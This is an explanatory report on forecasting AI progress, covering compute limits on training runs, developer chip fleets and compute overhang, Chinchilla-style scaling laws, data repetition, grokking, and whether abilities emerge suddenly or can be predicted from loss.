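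In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled all of these arrangements for a three-month run on chips like NVIDIA's H100. They found that chips start to lose much of their working time in runs above about 10^28 FLOP. Existing specialised links could raise that threshold to 10^30 FLOP. Runs above about 10^31 FLOP are impossible because even the smallest message takes too long to send. Bigger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers, could raise these limits. A shorter run would lower them because it leaves time for fewer updates.

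These results are theoretical, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to do somewhat worse. The results still allow a run several times larger than 10^27 FLOP, but they rule out compressing a very large run into a few days by adding chips. Faster chips help more than extra chips, provided that their memory and the links between them also speed up.

### The chips of 2026

NVIDIA's newest generation of chips, Rubin, reached full production in 2026. NVIDIA lists a peak training speed for each chip of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers. The H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022, reaches about 10^15 at 16-bit. The fourfold gain in 16-bit speed over four years is 1.41-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's trend for chip speed since 2018. Most of the improvement beyond that trend comes from lower precision.

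NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin chips. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10^27 FLOP in 181 days with 16-bit numbers, 41 days with 8-bit numbers or 21 days with 4-bit numbers. The shorter times help only if the model trains about as well at low precision.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, Blackwell, in 4-bit training. Blackwell dates from 2024, and the trend would double chip speed in two years, so Rubin is about 1.75 times as fast as the trend implies. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, also projects that a developer could train a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many chips as before.

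Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, describes the TPU 8t, a training chip that works in pods of 9,600. Each pod performs 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP per second, nearly three times as much as a pod of the previous generation. Vahdat writes that the system should shorten the development of leading models from months to weeks, and that up to a million chips can work as one cluster, with performance growing almost in proportion to the number of chips. If that holds in real training runs, communication between chips starts to limit training at a larger scale than a model based on H100s suggests.

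Developers rarely get a new generation of chips all at once. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Nesov notes that NVIDIA's GB200 racks came out in 2024 but that builders completed gigawatt-scale systems only in 2026. Factories and construction crews need months or years to produce everything that goes into a data centre, so forecasters can see the chips coming. Faster chips also cost more, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical gain in computing power per dollar at only about 30% a year.

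### How developers divide their chips

A developer's fleet is all the chips it owns or rents. Some serve customers, some run experiments, and some train the models that the company will release. A developer can therefore enlarge a training run by moving chips from another use, without buying anything.

In early 2025, OpenAI had little spare compute for a larger training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Josh You said that using about half of the chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for customers and experiments. The shortage was one reason GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

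The same run would now take a much smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five leading developers in H100-equivalents, which count faster chips as several H100s:

| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Share taken by 200,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 13% |
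| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 17% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 20% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 33% |

OpenAI's computing fleet grew about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that imply OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets will each grow roughly fourfold in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic divide their compute between developing models and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024 and about $2 billion on compute for serving customers. In 2025 the split was roughly even. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving them in 2025.

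Developers spend only a small part of their R&D compute budgets on the final training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put that share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6% and 12.3% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest pays for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A developer that put its whole R&D compute budget into final runs would have about 4 to 10 times as much to spend on them.

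No developer could stop its experiments for long to free up compute for a final training run, because the experiments show which training methods work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to a large run. Annual spending also makes the spare compute look larger than it is, since a final run uses many chips for only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 to 390,000 H100-equivalents that year. If the fleet stood near 200,000 in the middle of the year, GPT-4.5 would have used between a fifth and a half of it during the run.

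A similar calculation gives a rough idea of the reserve since then. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, guesses that the largest models of 2026 took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP to pretrain. You had expected no pretraining run above 10^27 FLOP until 2027. A three-month run of that size at 40% of peak speed would need about 420,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. Using half of the fleet would double the run's compute. This estimate of the run's size is unofficial, so the true reserve could be much larger or smaller.

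The chips also need fast connections to each other, which are easiest to provide at one site. Nesov estimates that OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is three times the guessed size of the year's largest runs. A developer can link several sites, but loses some efficiency by doing so.

Developers can also get chips from other companies, which can increase their compute suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers used less than half of them. For example, in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

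Few blocks of that size are available to rent. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents on long-term contracts, so it keeps the same chips for years. Contracts, supply and communication limits prevent developers from waiting until just before the deadline and then training on as many chips as possible. That would be the best plan if they could rent any number of chips for a week.

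Over several years, the world's supply of AI compute limits how much a developer can get. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that supply and quadruple their fleets each year while the total triples, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. Nesov estimates that the compute of leading training systems has recently grown about 14-fold every two years, but would grow only 2.2-fold every two years if spending stopped rising.

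### Compute overhang

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes a compute overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were free to, especially by using more compute for training. For example, if a developer kept its training runs the same size for a year while its available compute quadrupled, it would build up an overhang of 0.6 orders of magnitude.

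A developer could use this reserve suddenly if the chips were already installed and whatever had kept the developer from using them went away. A government might abruptly lift a cap on training runs, or the developer might find a way around the cap. The developer might also end a voluntary pause, or decide from its experiments that a large run was worth more than the work it would displace. If the government raised the cap gradually, the developer would use the reserve gradually too.

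Compute alone would not let a developer that paused catch up completely. AI Impacts compares two simple possibilities, in which the developer either returns to where it would have been or resumes at the old pace and stays behind. The truth is probably in between, because developers learn from each run. A run of 10^28 FLOP should go better if the same developer completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. Earlier models also bring in revenue, generate data and help with research, and a developer that paused would miss some of those benefits.

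A developer can also gain spare compute when a training run ends. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the chips used for training can then run many copies of the finished model. This increases the amount of work AI can do at once, even if no single copy becomes more capable.

### The largest likely step

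The estimates below are rough, and the trend already includes part of each increase. A developer that extended its training run to the limit, used a generation of chips as fast as Rubin at 4-bit precision, and doubled the share of its chips used for the run would get about 5 times the trend's compute (1.5 × 1.75 × 2), or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. This estimate is generous, because many leading runs are already longer than three months and new chips take time to install. A tenfold jump would also require most of the compute that normally goes to experiments.

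| Source | One-step multiplier | Multiplier beyond the trend | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer run, same finish date | 1.1–1.5 in effective compute | At most 1.5 | The run starts with older chips and algorithms |
| Longer run, later finish | 2–3 | About 1 or less | The frontier advances during the delay |
| New generation of chips | 2–3.5 | 1–1.75 | The largest gains need 4-bit training, and installation is slow |
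| Half of the fleet instead of a quarter | 2 | About 2 | Customers and experiments lose chips |
| Renting another company's data centre | About 1.25 | At most 1.25 | Few large blocks are available |
| All R&D compute put into final runs | 4–10 | At most 4–10, briefly | Experiments stop |

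## What more training does to prediction error

If a developer has five times the compute it expected, the improvement it can forecast best is the drop in the model's loss, or prediction error. Before a large run, developers train a series of small models, record the loss of each, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss at the planned size.

### The formula and its history

The most widely used formula is

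*L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b*

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from the small runs.

- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains it by the unpredictability of language, since the words so far rarely settle which word comes next.
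- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training data.

The last two terms add up to the reducible loss, which is all that more training can remove. Each tenfold increase in N or D shrinks its term by the same proportion, so the absolute gains get smaller. Reducible loss is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The slope differs between setups, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the formula as a local description of measured runs, not a universal law.

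Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that loss falls as a power of model size, data and compute. Their formula had no floor:

*L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D*

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that loss falls as a power law in model size and in data, with exponents of 0.076 for size (α_N) and 0.095 for data (α_D). Ten times as many parameters would therefore cut the loss by 16% if data were plentiful. The paper also concluded that a developer should use most of any extra compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times larger but train on only 1.9 times as many tokens. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were both very large models trained on only one or two tokens per parameter.

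Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that much of the disagreement with Kaplan's 2020 study arose because that study used small models and didn't count the parameters that represent individual tokens. When they simulated the 2022 study under those conditions, they got results close to Kaplan's.

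The formula with a floor comes from the 2022 paper, but its published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the runs from the colours of points on a published graph and fitted the formula again:

*L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658*

The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the paper's own advice. The constants' confidence intervals were so narrow that Hoffmann's team would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them. One of the lead authors confirmed that the main cause was averaging the errors instead of adding them up, which made the fitting software stop too early. Rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the error.

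The new constants are uncertain too. The standard error is 0.03 for E and 0.02 for each exponent, and *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the blog Shape of Code, reports mistakes in how the new team extracted the data. The correction still matters for forecasts because, according to Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI had used the old constants to put an upper bound on the compute needed for models that could replace human researchers.

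### Ten times the compute

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The table takes this run as an example starting point and gives the reducible loss if a developer has ten times as much compute.

| Use of the compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss |
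|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| All on longer training | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 0.114 |
| All on a larger model | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.112 |
| Split equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.104 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Training ten times longer gets about 81% of the gain from an equal split, and a split run could match it with six times the original compute. The difference almost disappears for smaller extensions. Training twice as long lowers the reducible loss to 0.140, the same as a split run with 1.9 times the original compute. Few developers could extend a run by more than two or three times, so a forecaster can treat longer training as nearly as good as any other extra compute, provided the original run was well balanced.

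Many runs are not balanced in this way. Smaller models are cheaper to serve, so developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens takes the same compute as Chinchilla and has a reducible loss of 0.214. Training it ten times longer lowers that loss by only 9%, compared with 27% for Chinchilla, because most of the remaining error comes from the model's size. Even Chinchilla could never get below 0.081 through longer training alone. Splitting the added compute between a larger model and more data would reach that level with 39 times the original compute.

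Total loss changes much less than reducible loss. Ten times the compute lowers it from 1.974 to 1.931 with longer training, or to 1.921 with an equal split, which is a drop of less than 3% in both cases. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from 13.9% to at most 14.6%.

### How far to trust the projection

Hoffmann's team fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The longer run in the example uses 28 times as many tokens, so the estimate is a large extrapolation. It also depends on the choice of constants. With the original ones, training ten times longer would lower the loss by 0.068 instead of 0.043.

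Forecasts can still be accurate when they extrapolate to much more compute. Marin, a community that trains open models, forecast the final loss of the largest model in its Delphi series and published the forecast before training the model. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although it was based on small runs that used 300 times less compute than the large one. In the Chinchilla example, an error of 0.2% is about a fifth of the reduction in loss from doubling the compute.

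One accurate forecast doesn't show that the small runs were consistent with only that forecast. Researchers usually fit the formula by starting a search from several thousand guesses at its constants and keeping the best result. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. They tested four sets of runs, including Delphi's, and extended each fit to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Among fits to the same runs, the predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

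Part of that spread arose because the usual search had not found the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits that were provably within 1% of the best one still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of good fits instead of one curve. Prediction is much easier for a developer planning a run five times larger than its last one, because the developer doesn't have to extend the curve nearly as far.

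The formula may also have the wrong shape. It adds the effects of size and data as if neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, compared hundreds of runs and found that raising size and data together lowered loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They propose

*L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E*

which is the usual formula when k is 1. In their main sets of runs, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. They fitted both versions to cheap runs and used them to predict expensive ones. The average error was 2.3% for the usual formula and 0.6% for theirs. An error of 2.3% is about as large as the whole effect of ten times the compute in the Chinchilla example.

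This does not overturn the case for longer training. The two versions were about equally accurate on Hoffmann's original data. With Chinchilla's numbers in either of the two main fits by Videau and colleagues, longer training gets at least nine-tenths of the gain from an equal split, although this also extrapolates far beyond their data.

The advice on how to divide compute between parameters and training tokens is more robust than the forecasts of loss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 Chinchilla paper's parameter counts differed from a standard calculation by up to 15%. They reran the analysis with three different sets of counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by a constant changed the best ratio, but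 the new ratio was the same for every compute budget. Adding a constant to each count did more harm because it made the best ratio rise or fall as compute increased.

### The unknown floor

E is hard to estimate because nobody has trained a model whose loss is close to it. Hoffmann's team estimated it at 1.69, and the corrected fit, which used largely the same runs, gave 1.82. When Schaeffer and colleagues added different constants to the parameter counts, the estimate ranged from 1.57 to 1.90. When Videau and colleagues let size and data interact, it fell from 1.75 to 1.14 on one set of runs and from 0.45 to almost zero on another. They don't conclude that E is zero. Their runs show the total loss, but not how much of it would remain however far training went.

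The estimate of E, the floor that loss approaches as models and training data grow, hardly affects forecasts for the next doubling, because every good fit has to agree with the measured losses nearby. It matters a lot over several orders of magnitude. Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above the floor if E is 1.82, but 0.28 above it if E is 1.69. A forecaster who sets the floor too high will expect progress to level off too soon.

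E also depends on the collection of text and how it is divided into tokens. A developer that tests on different text gets a different floor, so E isn't a general limit on what AI models can learn.

### Running out of fresh text

The formula assumes that every token is new. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP would train a model of 2.9 trillion parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies about 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. Using ten times the compute to train a model of the same size for longer requires ten times the tokens, but only 3.2 times as many if the developer splits the increase equally between model size and tokens.

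A developer without enough text can go over the same text again. Each complete pass is an epoch. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a simple formula for the value of repetition, in which the k-th pass over n tokens is worth

*n × δ^(k−1)*

fresh tokens, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, four passes are worth 3.4 passes over fresh text and ten are worth 6.5. No number of passes is worth more than ten. In the Chinchilla example, ten passes over the original 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the reducible loss to 0.119, only slightly worse than the 0.114 from fresh text. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in similar terms: a few passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and after that the benefit drops sharply.

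Newer experiments are less encouraging. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares repeated tokens with fresh ones in runs with 5 or 10 tokens per parameter. A repeated token was worth about 0.6 of a fresh one at four epochs and 0.1 or less at eight. Four epochs were therefore worth about 2.8 epochs of fresh data, and eight were worth at most 1.7.

The same study looked for the lowest loss that any amount of compute could reach with a fixed supply of text. With 0.5 billion tokens, the best result came from a model of 164 million parameters after 5.3 epochs. With 1.5 billion tokens, it came from a model of 361 million parameters after 6.1 epochs. With the smallest supply of text, moving to larger models and about seven epochs made the loss worse. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* also reports that loss starts to rise after too many repetitions, whereas the simple formula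 predicts that it levels off. The likely reason is that the model begins to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere.

These models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, so the numbers may not apply to current models. As a rough guide, about four passes over the same text are fairly safe, and anything beyond six is doubtful. At the newer study's rate, four passes over 16 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 45 trillion fresh tokens, not quite enough for the 10^27 FLOP run above. A developer short of text would do better to make the model larger, but only up to a point, because a larger model doesn't reduce the data term.

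### Poor settings and better algorithms

A developer can also waste compute by choosing the wrong model size and amount of data. According to the corrected formula, Gopher's reducible loss was about 0.175, while Chinchilla's was 0.157 with the same compute. Training a smaller model on more data reduced the loss about as much as multiplying the compute by 1.9 would have.

Few mistakes of that size are likely to remain. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a common shortcut for choosing model size, which fits a parabola to the losses of runs with equal compute. Applied to Meta's data for Llama 3, the shortcut overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60%. Using that estimate would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million, because loss changes very little near the best model size.

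Other settings can distort the forecast. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each update moves the parameters, and its best value depends on the size and length of the run. If a developer tunes its small runs well and its large run badly, the large model will do worse than forecast. If it tunes only the large run well, the model will beat the forecast because of the better tuning rather than the extra compute.

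New algorithms can mislead a forecaster in a similar way when their benefits depend on scale. Suppose that ten times the compute multiplies reducible loss by 0.66 with the current algorithm and by 0.60 with a new one, but that the new one's reducible loss is 10% higher in small tests. A developer that ran only those tests would reject the new algorithm. With ten times the compute used in the tests, the two algorithms have the same reducible loss. With a thousand times, the new algorithm's is 17% lower, and the current algorithm would need almost three times as much compute to match it.

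Conversely, an improvement that looks good in small models can fade in large ones. A formula fitted to one algorithm doesn't predict either effect. OpenAI's loss has recently been falling faster, and this may include gains that such a formula would miss, since the company credits research as well as compute.

### Grokking

These effects are all gradual. In grokking, by contrast, a small network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues reported the effect in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table, such as division modulo 97, in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts, and tested them on the rest. In the best-known example, a network trained on half the table got those answers almost perfectly right within 1,000 updates. It showed very little sign of getting the other half right until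 about 100,000 updates, and took close to a million to master it.

If large language models behaved like this, a developer might continue a run that seemed to have stalled and get a sudden jump in ability. *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) gives some evidence for a milder version. Li, Fan and Zhou studied saved copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training, and found that the model could fit a group of training texts long before it improved on related test questions. The delay differed between groups, so the improvements came at different times rather than in one jump.

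Most large runs also lack the conditions that produced the original result. The small network went over its table roughly 100,000 times, whereas a language model sees most of its text once or a few times, and its loss gets worse when developers repeat the text too often. Even the sudden jump had a gradual cause. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that a network learning modular addition built up a general method for getting the answer while its test scores were still poor. The scores jumped when the network discarded what it had memorised.

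The arithmetic networks had to train for 100 to 1,000 times as long as they took to memorise their data. Doubling or tripling the length of a large run is a far smaller increase.

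## What lower error says about new abilities

Forecasts of when AI capabilities will arrive depend on what models can do, which loss indicates only indirectly. Most surprises will probably come from predicting abilities from loss, because the same small drop in loss can leave one test score unchanged and raise another from near zero to more than half.

### Small gains over many steps

Suppose that a task takes 50 steps and that a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the other steps, then

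*chance of completing the task = p^50*

The model completes the task about 0.5% of the time when *p* is 0.90 and about 61% of the time when *p* is 0.99. An observer who looks only at finished tasks sees an ability appear where there was almost none, although the model was already getting nine out of ten steps right.

| Steps the model gets right | Completes 10 steps | Completes 50 steps | Completes 500 steps |
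|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically never |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Practically never |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ (1 − *p*) steps. That is 7 steps at 90% and 69 at 99%. Halving the error rate doubles that length. If longer jobs differ from shorter ones only in having more steps, METR's time horizon should grow in the same way.

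The formula also gives a rough idea of what extra compute could do. In the Chinchilla example, five times the trend's compute, a generous estimate of what a developer could get in one jump, would lower reducible loss by about a quarter. If mistakes per step also fell by a quarter, which is only a guess, a model that got 98% of steps right would get 98.5% right. Its success rate would rise from 82% to 86% on 10-step tasks and from 36% to 47% on 50-step tasks, but would stay near zero on 500-step tasks. The longest task it could complete half the time would grow by a third.

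Real tasks differ from this model in two ways. If one step is beyond an AI system's ability, its success rate stays at zero until it learns that step, however much it improves at the others. AI systems can also correct their own mistakes. A system that makes a mistake on 10% of steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% of steps right the first time. Learning to check its own work could therefore expand what a system can do as much as a tenfold fall in its error rate.

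### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave abilities that appear suddenly their usual name. It defines an ability as emergent if extrapolating smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored near zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Models did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences until Google's PaLM, which used about a hundred times more compute (about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP).

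Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) answered with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps mostly come from the way researchers mark the answers. If a model has to produce every digit of a sum correctly to get any credit, its score behaves like *p^50* in the example above and shoots up even though the probability of each digit improves smoothly. They supported this in three ways:

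- They marked GPT-3's arithmetic again, this time by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one. The jumps turned into gradual improvement.
- They looked at claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two strict scoring rules, which gave no credit for a near miss.
- They made apparently sudden abilities appear in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing similarly strict rules.

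Small tests can also hide weak abilities. A model with a 0.5% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 tasks in a test, so researchers may conclude that it has no ability at all.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. They found that a model's loss on the correct answers often improved while its score was still at chance level, which fits Schaeffer's account. But they thought it was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tests, where the model only has to choose an answer and can't fail by getting one digit wrong.

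Even if the scoring rule causes a jump, the jump matters when the rule is task completion. One false step invalidates a proof, and a fatal mistake in the sixth hour of a programming job means the agent hasn't completed it. If the milestone is that AI completes such work, its date depends on when the success rate goes from 0.5% to 61%, however smoothly each step improved. The criticism is still useful to forecasters because it suggests tracking reliability per step. They can use that to calculate roughly when AI will be able to complete whole tasks, whereas the completion rate stays near zero until shortly before the jump.

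There is also no neutral scale that could show whether an ability really jumped. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* examines several measures of ability and finds that equal intervals on them don't correspond to equal gains. For example, if someone's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two rises are about equal in log-odds, but they aren't equal gains in mathematical ability. The post also raises the possibility that the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizon, comes from a flaw that the two measures share. Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by naming a checkable milestone in advance, because they then have to predict only when models will reach it.

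### Predicting test scores

Scoring rules don't cause the whole difficulty, because predicting the underlying probabilities and converting them into scores often fails too. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer followed compute closely. The relationship weakened when the researchers compared the correct answer with the wrong ones on offer, and weakened again when they marked the model's top choice right or wrong.

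For example, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 35%, so it gets the question wrong. A larger model might give the correct answer 36% but the same wrong answer 40%, so its score is still zero. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change, and average loss gives little information about that.

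OpenAI had some success with open-ended questions. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in a test called HumanEval, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the success rate, which removes the jump that many steps create:

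*ln(p^50) = 50 × ln(p)*

This quantity improves smoothly if *p* does. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The forecast was very accurate for the one group OpenAI showed in detail and nearly as accurate for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The same report gives an example of a result that no such curve would have predicted. In a test called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even if the bet turned out badly. Models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's programming skill because smaller models already had some of it and OpenAI knew which skill to look for.

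### Compute and attainable scores

A developer usually cares about the finished product, which has gone through further training after pretraining. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked how well a finished model can score if its developer spent a given amount of compute on pretraining. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks they fitted an S-shaped curve:

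*attainable score = y₀ + L ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))*

Here C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve and L is the height of the rise. The constants *a* and *b* set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The curve marks the score that 98% of models with that much compute don't exceed, so it describes what good work after pretraining can achieve, not the average result. At 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, it gives these scores:

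| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, for three pairs of periods ending in March 2025. On four benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was mathematics, where newer models beat the old curve more often than the intended 2% of the time. Developers were getting better mathematics performance from the same pretraining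 compute, so a forecast based on compute alone would have been too low.

The result is encouraging for familiar benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about a training run that uses a record amount of compute. To avoid extrapolating, Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only at amounts of compute that the earlier period already covered. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve's average error in the share of models under the line was 2.2 percentage points, a small improvement on the 3.6 points from ignoring compute. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of training method could raise the whole curve, as seems to have happened in mathematics.

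On tests of knowledge such as MMLU-Pro, models fresh from pretraining already scored close to what was attainable after further training, but in mathematics and instruction-following they scored far below it. Before further training, models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than smaller ones, even though the attainable score rose steadily with compute. A developer that tests a large model straight after pretraining may therefore badly underestimate what the model gained from longer pretraining.

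### What average loss leaves out

Average loss can barely change when a model gains an ability, because most tokens have nothing to do with that ability. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult deduction, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 50%, up from 1% for the old model. The new model makes the deduction about half the time, while the old one almost never did, but average loss falls by only about 0.004, a twentieth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's code.

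In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this loss of detail matters. They trained a small neural network to predict how a language model's scores on 66 tasks would change during training, based on its scores so far and the probabilities the language model gave to 256,000 individual tokens. They trained the network on runs of language models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. They then showed it the first 20% of new runs, some of them for models with up to 12 billion parameters, and asked it to predict the rest.

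The neural network's predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to each task's score, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss instead of making it forecast the loss. The network's errors were about four times as large on new families of models as on new runs of familiar ones. The network was also better at predicting which of two training setups would end up with the higher score. It was right 77% of the time, against about 64% for the usual method.

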